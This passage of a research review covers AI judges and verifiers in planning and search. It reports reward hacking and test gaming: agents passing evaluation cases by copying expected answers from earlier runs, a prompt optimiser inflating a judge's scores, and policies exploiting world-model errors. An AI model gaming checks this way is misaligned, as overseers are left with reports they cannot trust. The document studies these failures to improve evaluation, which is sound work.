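
| Goal | Simulated images, no judge | Simulated images, with judge | Real images, no judge | Real images, with judge |
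|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the blocks to one area | 10% | 58% | 20% | 78% |
| Group them by colour | 42% | 98% | 64% | 100% |
| Put them in a line | 8% | 66% | 4% | 56% |

The version without a judge chains PaLM-E's proposals and the resulting videos together, so generating alternatives and having the judge choose among them made a very large difference. More search also raised the planner's success rate for lines in real images, from 4% with one video per round to 22% with 16 videos and 56% with 16 videos and a second beam.

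These figures measure whether the video shows the goal, not whether a robot could carry out the plan. Under the stated criterion, a plan in which a block jumped into line could still count as complete.

The execution results come from a stricter test, in which a simulated robot acted on the plans and a program checked the actual positions of the blocks. The robot moved the blocks to the right area in 64% of trials, grouped them by colour in 92%, and put them in a line in 16%. The best results from four other methods were 22%, 26% and 4%. Du and colleagues also show real robots completing tasks like these, but give no success rates for the real robots.

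The fall from 66% to 16% on the line task does not directly measure prediction error, because the simulated robot planned only two rounds at a time, replanned repeatedly, and had a fixed number of movements. On the task of moving blocks to one area, execution did slightly better than the video plans.

More search also improved execution. The share of completed lines rose from 0% with four candidate videos and one round of lookahead to 16% with 16 candidates, two rounds and two beams. Over this range, selecting more strongly on the judge's score led to better real outcomes, even though Du and colleagues found faults in the videos.

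### Jumping blocks and hidden blocks

Du and colleagues describe two kinds of video that score higher than they should. In one, an important object jumps straight to its intended position. In the other, the last image hides part of the scene that would count against the plan.

When a block jumps into place in a predicted video, the judge may still assess the image correctly, since the block is in the position described in the goal text and few steps remain. But the robot can't make a block jump, so the real outcome will be worse than predicted. In that case, all of the error comes from the video prediction.

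A hidden block is more like the missing refund terms in the hotel example. If the robot's arm covers a red block that is still in the wrong corner, the judge may give a high score because the error isn't visible.

Either fault can cause trouble even if it is rare. If 3% of videos contained a helpful jump, a set of 16 would include at least one about 39% of the time, and the planner would tend to choose it. The next round would then start from the false image.

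Planners that measure the distance to a goal image can fail in a similar way. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that longer optimisation in a maze task kept reducing the predicted distance after real progress had stalled.

### The threshold and what it discards

Du and colleagues address this problem by discarding any video that improves the score by more than a fixed amount. For the block tasks, the limit was 50 steps per video. They compared plans made with different limits and chose the highest limit at which the plans still looked physically plausible. For a two-armed robot that stacked bowls and cups, they used 15.

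The rule is cheap and needs no knowledge of physics, because it treats sudden progress as a sign of an error. Sudden progress can be real, however, and errors can be small. In this hypothetical example, the judge estimates that 120 steps remain before the next action:

| What the video shows | Steps left | Improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm pushes one block closer to its place | 105 | 15 | Kept |
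| One long push brings three blocks into place | 60 | 60 | Discarded, although it is possible |
| A block jumps across the table | 40 | 80 | Discarded |
| A block slides a little way with nothing touching it | 80 | 40 | Kept, and chosen |

The planner rejects the best real action and picks an impossible one, because the impossible one stays under the limit. Several small slides in a row could move a block across the table.

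The rule can also discard a good video when the earlier estimate was wrong. If the arm was covering a correctly placed block, the judge may have overestimated the remaining steps. Once the arm moves away, the estimate drops sharply, and the program treats the correction as a fault. Du and colleagues don't report results without the threshold, so it is unclear how much the threshold helped.

### Realistic video and useful video

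Du and colleagues expected larger video models and more training data to reduce these errors. That is reasonable, but more realistic video does not necessarily predict outcomes more accurately. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the same agents different video models and measuring how often the agents completed their tasks.

In one task, an agent moves through a simulated home to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. Success was only loosely related to visual quality and more closely related to *controllability*, which the researchers measured by comparing the predicted view after an action with the real one. Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, raised the success rate from 50.3% to 58.3% without extra training. A much smaller model, SVD, reached 61.0% after training on recorded actions and their results.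 The commercial model Runway Gen4 was an exception to the pattern, reaching the highest rate, 64.8%, without such training.

Handling objects was harder. An agent without a video model completed 44.5% of robot-arm tasks, and agents with untrained video models completed 44.0% to 44.5%. The best trained model raised completion to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. A weaker starting policy gained much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the difficulty of predicting contact and precise motion. A video can look sharp and natural but incorrectly predict whether the gripper is holding a cup.

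### Judging the motion as well as the result

A judge that sees only the last image can't tell a push from a jump. Du and colleagues suggested showing it the whole video, and two systems from 2026 give their judges information about the motion. Both systems use general vision-language models without fine-tuning them on robot runs, which also removes one limit on the goals the judges can score.

Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *NovaPlan*, generate videos of a human hand doing a task and convert the motion into movements of a real robot arm. Before the arm moves, a critic checks each video in a fixed order:

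1. Does the intended object move?
2. Do objects keep their shape, with none appearing from nowhere?
3. Does the motion match the instruction?
4. Does the last image show the desired result?

The critic receives the last image of each video and a *flow image*, which traces the object's path. It selected a valid video 98.8% of the time with the flow image but only 42.4% of the time with the video frames alone, because a video can end with a good image even if the object never made the movement that should lead to it.

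With NovaPlan, the robot completed 23 of 30 trials across three multi-step tasks. Checking the videos was only part of the reason, because NovaPlan also generates a new video from the real camera image before each action. When Fu and colleagues had it reuse the videos from its original plan, it completed 13 trials. They also built a planner in the style of Du and colleagues' system, using NovaPlan's video generator and controller. It did as well as NovaPlan at finding an object hidden in a drawer but worse at stacking and sorting blocks. Fu and colleagues warn that a video can pass every check and still be physically wrong, and they would not run the robot unsupervised.

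The planner in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes ten action sequences from a robot policy, predicts a video for each, and has Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the videos. The prompt warns about physically implausible events, such as objects that move when the gripper is only near them, objects that keep moving after the gripper has withdrawn, and goal states that appear after a sudden jump. Gemini has to name the cause of the movement before it decides whether the task succeeded, which should make it harder to work backwards from a good last frame. Among the successful videos, the planner gives priority to the most realistic.

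In simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate rose with the number of candidates. But the video model was biased towards success. When the researchers rated its videos by hand, policies succeeded more often in the videos than in the simulator. One false success among the ten videos could decide the choice, and the prompt is meant to prevent this. The researchers didn't compare this prompt with a plain one, so it's unknown how much the physics rules contribute.

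Strict rules can also reject good videos. Gemini's prompt includes the rule that nothing has momentum, which suits the simulator. In a real kitchen, the same rule would reject a video of a cupboard door swinging shut after a push. General models seem prone to false alarms even without that rule. *RoboGaze* (2026) reports that standard vision-language judges correctly judged only 17% of fault-free robot videos. Adding a second model to verify each reported fault raised this to 85%.

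### Running a successful plan twice

Another way to catch an impossible video is to generate a second one from the same actions. A video model starts from random noise, so the two videos can differ. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replay every apparently successful action sequence with fresh noise and have the judge assess the new video. They discard the run if the judge labels it a failure.

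They used this check in reinforcement learning, where the robot's policy practises inside the video model, rather than in a search at the moment of acting. Both uses carry a similar danger, that an action succeeds in the predicted video but fails on the real robot. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a grasp that does this, and point out that training on such videos rewards the policy for exploiting the model's mistakes. To reduce this problem, they start some practice runs close to the critical moment, such as from a state where the robot has failed before, so that fewer errors build up before the grasp.

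In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the second run raised the average success rate from 49.4% to 52.3% with one video model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with another. The gains were largest on long tasks, where random errors have more time to accumulate. Generating videos took 1.3 times as long, because only apparent successes need a second video.

Like averaging a judge's repeated ratings, requiring a plan to look successful in two generated videos catches random errors but not consistent ones. If a plan that would fail looks successful in 30% of videos, it passes both checks only 9% of the time. But if the video model makes the same mistake in 90% of its videos, the plan passes both checks 81% of the time. The method also rejects some good plans, since one that looks successful in 80% of videos passes both checks only 64% of the time.

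*HaWMPO* (2026) deals with consistent mistakes more directly. It trains a separate model on the differences between generated videos and recordings of the same actions, then uses that model's reliability estimates to adjust the reward. These estimates may be less accurate for actions unlike the recorded ones.

A second video does not help if the judge is poor. On one group of tasks, Wang and colleagues' judge, Qwen3-VL, recognised only about a quarter of the successful runs, even when it saw accurate videos from the simulator. They also found that a short, simple prompt worked better than prompts with detailed robot-specific criteria, which made the judge too strict. The two systems use different judges and have different needs, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with Alzayer and colleagues' approach. A planner choosing among ten videos needs to find one good plan, while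 a policy in training learns little if the judge rejects most of its successes.

### Critics trained on failures

Du and colleagues trained their judge on successful runs. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested the effect of also training a critic on failures. They ran a robot policy several times from the same starting position and collected pairs of images, one from a success and one from a failure at the same moment. They trained a small Qwen model to pick the image that showed more progress. Because the starting positions matched, the model could learn which small differences mattered, such as a gripper a millimetre out of line.

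On eight simulated kitchen tasks, this critic picked the right image 93.6% of the time. Gemini 3, without special training, scored 54.7%, barely better than guessing. A critic trained only on successes reached 88.6% overall but was much worse at telling successes from failures.

To use the critic, the researchers sampled 100 action sequences from the policy and kept five that differed from one another. A video model predicted the last image for each sequence. The critic compared every pair, and the robot carried out the sequence with the most votes.

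| Real task, 50 trials | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cup on a block | 23 | 32 |
| Pick up a Lego block | 11 | 16 |
| Put a Lego block in a bowl | 6 | 8 |

The average gain was 11 percentage points. On the two Lego tasks, a critic trained only on successes achieved just one more success than the policy alone. Failures therefore seem essential to the training data, though the numbers are small. The video model still caused some mistakes, for example by showing a successful grasp when the real gripper missed the block.

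In simulation, the average success rate over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. The simulator rendered the candidate videos, so this experiment, like the one with real computer screenshots, had no prediction error. The critic helped most with doors, buttons and levers, where progress is probably easy to see. Success rates fell on five tasks, four of which involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere else. For example, the rate for moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 88.8% to 75.7%. Inaccurate videos can't explain that drop, but the critic may have misjudged accurate ones, or the program may have given it worse options, because choosing five sequences for variety favours unusual movements over the policy's typical ones.

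## What happens when search selects harder against an imperfect judge

A planner that scores more candidates is more likely to find a good plan, but also more likely to find one that the judge overrates. Most of the agents described so far chose among 20 candidates or fewer at a time. Du and colleagues' robot planner searched far more widely and sometimes exploited faults in its predicted videos. Two small models show how the balance between these two effects changes as the number of candidates grows. Both leave out prediction error, so every mistake comes from the judge.

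### Random noise in the scores

Suppose each plan's true worth U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is S = U + E, where E is independent noise with the same distribution. The planner draws N plans and takes the one with the highest score.

The variance of S is 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2. Let m_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Since U and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, each accounts for half of any given score on average:

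$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{winner's score} = \sqrt{2}\,m_N, \qquad \text{winner's worth} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true worth | True worth if 1% of errors are huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With ordinary noise (the third column), more search keeps helping. The judge's overestimate also grows, from 1.25 with 16 candidates to 2.29 with 1,000. The overestimate doesn't make the choice worse, but it misleads an agent that stops once a score passes a threshold. Noise also makes the search less efficient, since this judge needs about 100 candidates to reach a worth of 1.77, which a perfect judge would reach with 16.

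Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so only errors that differ between outputs can change which one is chosen.

The last column differs only in assuming that one plan in 100 gets an error large enough to beat every ordinary score. These errors vary so much in size that true worth doesn't affect which of these plans scores highest. The planner avoids choosing one only if none of its N candidates has such an error, which has probability 0.99^N. The expected worth of the chosen plan peaks at about 20 candidates and then falls to that of a random plan.

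*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It examines how the expected true worth of plans that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true worth and has light tails (extreme values are very rare), expected worth keeps rising for as long as better plans exist. If the error has heavy tails and true worth does not, expected worth returns to the average of all plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

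The chosen plan can be worse than a random one only if the judge's large errors tend to occur on bad plans. They do in the hotel example, where a room is often cheap because it is non-refundable. A judge that overlooks refund terms and rewards low prices will prefer the wrong rooms, and a longer list of hotels gives it more such rooms to choose from.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two trained scoring models were mostly consistent with light tails rather than heavy ones. They also point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. Most judges in agent search return a number between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any single error, but many bad plans can still receive a top score.

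### When good plans are rare

In the second model, the judge only accepts or rejects plans. One plan in 100 is good, the judge accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and the program picks at random among the accepted plans. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are good and 9,900 are bad. The judge accepts 90 of the good ones and 495 of the bad ones, so 90 of the 585 accepted plans, or about 15%, are good.

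Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that such a search returns a good plan. Let a be the probability that a plan is both good and accepted (here 0.009), and s the probability that it is accepted at all (0.0585). Then

$$P_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the N plans. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the product approaches its upper limit, a/s.

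| Plans tried | A good plan is among them | Returns a good plan | Returns a bad plan | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 15% | 9.5% | 52.4% | 38.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% | 84.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0.0% |

After 1,000 tries, the search has almost certainly generated a good plan, but it returns a good plan less than a sixth of the time. Iyengar found a similar gap in real data. Given enough attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but choosing its most common answer gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

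The ceiling depends mainly on how often the judge accepts bad plans. If the judge accepted every good plan, the ceiling would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it accepted 0.5% of bad plans instead of 5%, the ceiling would rise to 65%. The ceiling also depends on the task. When half of all plans are good, 95% of the plans this judge accepts are good, so it would look excellent in a test on easy tasks.

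The search returns 5.5 bad plans for every good one, however long it runs. The longer search is therefore an improvement only if a bad plan loses less than about 18% of what a good one gains. If it loses more, the planner should not act on this judge's acceptances.

Because real tasks vary in difficulty, it is best to stop searching after a finite number of attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and an incorrect one that had passed the standard tests lost between 0 and 8 points. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks,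 so programs that pass only after many attempts tend to come from harder tasks, where they are more often wrong.

Shared bias limits the gains from search even when there are several judges. In the model, requiring a second judge with independent errors to agree would raise the share of good plans among those accepted from 15% to 77%, but the second judge adds nothing if both accept the same bad plans. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to a mathematics benchmark were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and brought no real gain. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 candidates. Repetition helped only where the errors differed, as with the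 averaged web judgments.

### Searches that discard the right path

In both models, the judge sees only finished plans, but a tree search also relies on scores for unfinished ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests how scoring unfinished work performs as the search grows.

The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter models to write solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. At each step, the search generated eight continuations for every partial solution it kept, and a trained verifier selected the best. One type of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and another judged whether each step was correct. For comparison, the models also wrote the same number of complete solutions independently, with no verifier. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

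With one finished solution, the search was far better, by more than 20 points in some cases. On the competition problems, independent attempts overtook the first type of verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives the search's advantage with this verifier and the DeepSeekMath model, in percentage points:

| Finished solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, left out of training |
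|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

In 77% to 89% of failures, the search had generated a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low to keep. This is the same kind of error as rejecting "agend" in the crossword. The loss was largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search should be most useful.

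In most of these results, search's success rate still rose with more solutions, only more slowly, so they don't show search making its own output worse. But when the researchers kept eight partial solutions at a time and generated more and more candidates to choose them from, the success rate stopped improving and sometimes fell. The measure also favours independent attempts, because a user needs one answer and the measure leaves out the step of picking the right one out of 32.

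### Judges that agree overall but choose badly

Developers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with reference scores across many tasks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can be misleading. The study used 5,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100.

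The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Picking the judge's top-rated answer gave 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

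Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. If a planner finds four hotel rooms and the judge gives each of them 0.8, that score may be reasonable for each room, but the planner has to choose among them at random.

Including obviously bad answers in the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge better at telling similar answers apart. A newer model, GPT-5.2, did much better on a smaller sample, achieving 69.4% of the possible improvement. These percentages are approximate because the reference scores, which came with the dataset, are imperfect.

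In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn that a judge's measured accuracy may not predict how well it works in selection or search. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents were less accurate at finding one sound run among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing the sound run with a single flawed one.

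### More candidates and more checking

Other experiments found steady gains from much larger searches. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one 50 times. If several solutions had average scores within 0.05 of the highest, the model compared them in pairs.

| Problems solved | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | 200 solutions, checked |
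|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench Math | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

These results come from single runs, but their direction is consistent. The largest gains came from increasing both the number of solutions and the number of checks. That takes 10,000 checks per problem, before any comparisons.

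This can work even when success is very rare. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions was right, and 124 shared the same wrong answer. The right solution scored 0.98, and the best-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76, so taking the highest score found the right solution. If the program had instead picked at random from everything scoring above 0.5, as in the second model, it would have been choosing among up to 26 solutions, only one of them correct. A search that takes the highest score depends mainly on how reliable the judge is at the very top of its scale.

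Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge became more accurate as the number of solutions grew, even when they counted only problems with at least one correct solution. Their explanation is that a larger set is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also written clearly and completely, which makes it easier to recognise as correct.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with its own list of criteria, which a judge used to choose among a model's answers. The average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the chosen answers. One of the two judges was a smaller model from the grader's family, so some of its gain could reflect mistakes it shared with the grader.

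When the same judges guided a search through half-written answers, the results were mixed. On the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 without search, between 40.5 and 45.7 with search at the smallest setting, and no more than 54.8 at the largest. On the medical questions, search at the largest setting raised its score from 52.2 to between 60.4 and 66.0.

This suggests one reason these results differ from those of Yu and colleagues, whose verifiers had to score unfinished solutions. Yu and colleagues also used small trained verifiers that scored each step, while Zhao and colleagues used a much more capable model that checked every solution 50 times. In both studies with steady gains, the model that wrote the answers also stayed the same, so it could not adapt to the judge's mistakes.

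### Training against a judge

Selection at run time chooses among outputs that a model already produces. If the model produces an output with probability q, best-of-N selection returns it with probability at most N × q. If the judge wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as excellent, that error can affect at most 0.16% of choices among 16 candidates. Training has no such limit, because it can make a rare output common, and the change carries over to every later task.

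In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers on the test set, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but the original judge, with its weights frozen, accepted 89% of them, up from 65%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of them. A panel of three judges, all of which had to agree, accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, so rewarding accepted answers had caused the increase in acceptance.

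The size of the effect is limited by how often the model is wrong, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a short format without reasoning. When the model could reason, 76% to 88% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between acceptance and true success after training was only 9 to 13 points. In a repetition with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

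Zhou also tested selection without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then acted as the judge that chose among them. The judge accepted about 47% of programs when it had one candidate and about 88% of those chosen from 16, but the share that passed the real tests only went from 27% to 29%. Selection alone can therefore cause overoptimisation, although here it left program quality about the same and only made the judge's score much less informative.

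Liu and colleagues' survey describes a similar contrast for judges that score each reasoning step. These judges often work well for selection at run time but can be severely exploited when used as a training reward.

Run-time selection is less limited when an agent takes many steps. Picking the best of five actions makes any one action at most five times as likely, so a planner that does this ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as likely. This kind of search still finds the judge's errors by accident, whereas the agents in Alex Turner's argument have a reason to look for them. In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi adds a case between selection and training, in which a program keeps rewriting an agent's instructions to raise its score. The model's weights stay the same, but an exploit in the instructions can affect every later task.

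### Comparing, solving first and measuring the judge

Comparison removes many of the ties that ratings produce. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare answers in pairs, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement instead of 21.1%. The sample included some easy pairs, which raised both figures. A less complete test with four candidates also favoured comparison, but in a stricter one that accounted for the number of tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than rating. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four candidates to 120 for 16. Zhao and colleagues' method avoids most of this work by comparing only the top-rated solutions.

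Comparison can't correct a shared bias. A judge that overlooks refund terms will overlook them in both rooms and choose the cheaper one.

The judge can also work out its own answer before it assesses the candidate. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate throughout. Andrade and colleagues' two-step web judge similarly began by describing how people usually complete a task.

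This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, the method reduced the excess in the acceptance rate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also needs an answer that a program can match exactly, and a task like writing "a coherent passage" has no such answer.

Iyengar's method uses a small sample of tasks with known answers to estimate the judge's error rates, then chooses the number of attempts and the acceptance threshold. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one. On a set of software repairs, requiring a judge's approval reduced success from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one attempt, because the judge rejected correct repairs and there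 were no other attempts to use instead. A lenient threshold was best with two attempts, and a stricter one was best with four or more.

The developer has to repeat these measurements when the model that generates the candidates changes. On one programming benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the standard tests. GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong programs, but 31% of them passed.

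### Deterministic checks

A *deterministic check* is code that applies a fixed rule, such as refusing to confirm a booking unless the page's cancellation field says "free cancellation". In the second model, a check that removes 90% of the bad plans the judge accepts would raise the share of good plans from 15% to 65%. *T1* (2025) proves a related result for a simple case with two possible answers: the better a verifier is at rejecting the wrong answer, the more likely best-of-N selection is to return the right one.

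A deterministic check always gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues used such tests in their experiment, and the tests passed faulty programs. They treat proof checkers as an exception, because a proof that passes is certain to be valid. No such checker exists for most requests to an agent. A program can check a price, a date or whether a file exists, but not whether a hotel is "somewhere quiet", so the judge still has to decide that part.

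Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of using judges and checks in production, mainly for reviewing contracts. In one suite, agents passed all 47 cases by copying the expected answers from files from earlier runs. In a clean environment without tools, the same system passed 68.1%. The copied answers did match the reference, so a better judge would have passed them too. The remedy was to remove the agents' access to the files.

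The team noticed the problem because the agents had passed a case whose reference answer was wrong. The answer treated a single full stop as a serious contract violation, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this one so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

A program that rewrote an agent's instructions raised the judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. In an earlier prototype, a program removed the judge's entire scoring guide. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software replaced them with a default score of 3 out of 5. Human ratings were usually close to 3, so the measured error went down, and the program kept the broken version.

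Wahi responded by building a system in which fixed rules limit how much a revision can change, block instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format still works. A language model also reviews each revision, but it can't overrule a rejection by these rules. The system reverses any revision that lowers the pass rate on the training cases.

Over about 50 rounds of revision, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi did not run the system without the checks for comparison, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Six of the 13 changes were reversed after the pass rate fell, and in some suites that rate comes from a language-model judge. The checks also cannot correct some of the judge's errors. The judge once failed an agent for flagging an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a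 stray semicolon, and Wahi lists this kind of mistake as unsolved.

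## The proposal to use a language model as the human value function

The judges in agent search score one task at a time, such as a hotel booking or a coding problem. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett proposed a much broader use. He argued that developers would soon be able to "query multimodal GPT-N about whether an outcome is bad or good" and use the answers as a *value function*, which assigns a value to any outcome. GPT-N stands for a future model that reads images as well as text. In the planner's notation, the goal text becomes something close to "is this good for people?":

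$$V(o) = J(o,\, g_{\text{good}})$$

Barnett addressed the argument to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. All three replied.

### What Barnett claimed

MIRI often explained AI risk with stories about badly specified goals. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the wish can come true in ways that kill her. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the magic broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which obeys Mickey Mouse's order to fill a cauldron and floods the room because the order left out everything else Mickey cared about.

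Barnett took these stories as evidence that MIRI expected two separate difficulties: specifying an objective that matches what people value, and making an AI pursue it. He argued that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, because it usually did what users meant, even when their words were imprecise, and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. He expected that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, and he offered to bet on it.

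His definition required a value function to give its answer in a form that other software can use. Understanding human values was not enough, because an AI could know exactly what people want and still lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 meets this requirement because a program can send it a description of an outcome and use the reply as a score, as WebDreamer does.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about these values, or that anyone knows how to make an agent pursue them. When a participant asked him for a concrete plan, he agreed to a rough one in which the model scores the results of an agent's work and the agent is trained with those scores as its reward. He gave this strategy a better than even chance of working, assuming researchers also work out how to get the agent to adopt the intended objective. He also expected strange faults if an agent optimised a human-level specification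 to the extreme.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that an AI's ability to predict human preferences is separate from whether it shares them. He had always expected a superintelligence to predict easily what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into what the system wants, and accurate prediction does little to help with that. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use them but whose main obstacle was never friction in the bearings. He later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the essay likewise concerns what an AI must be made to want.

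Barnett answered that he had accepted this distinction from the start. His claim was about an explicit function outside the agent, which developers could inspect and use. He endorsed another participant's summary of the argument: if human values are complex, an AI is unlikely to end up caring about them by chance, but a very short piece of code that calls GPT and asks what is good now points to roughly those values.

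One critic objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. That person would also have human moral judgment, but nobody thinks the call would solve the problem. Defenders of Barnett's argument replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can read a whole plan and respond at every step. This is a real advantage, since Koh and colleagues' web agent requested 20 judgments for every page it scored, which no person would want to provide. But being fast and cheap doesn't make the judgments more accurate, and a faster judge also lets the agent search more plans, which gives it more chances to find one the judge overrates.

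Bensinger argued that good values don't come automatically with good predictions. A false belief tends to cause errors on many tasks, so training on almost any of them helps to correct it. But wrong values need not cause errors, because a system that is indifferent to people can be just as good at astrophysics as one that cares about them.

Another participant pointed out that developers choose what to reward, so they can penalise bad conduct as directly as bad predictions. Bensinger replied with an example in which developers train an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose the AI instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and works out that making diamonds for now will help it do so. As long as it makes diamonds, it behaves like an AI with the intended goal, so training rewards both equally. The example doesn't show how likely training is to produce the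 wrong goal, and the participants disagreed about whether current models have goals of this kind at all.

Barnett expected the ability to follow intentions to become more apparent as models improved, but the behaviour of newer models gives his case mixed support. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. These observations are one person's impression of one model.

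### Everyday judgment and full reflection

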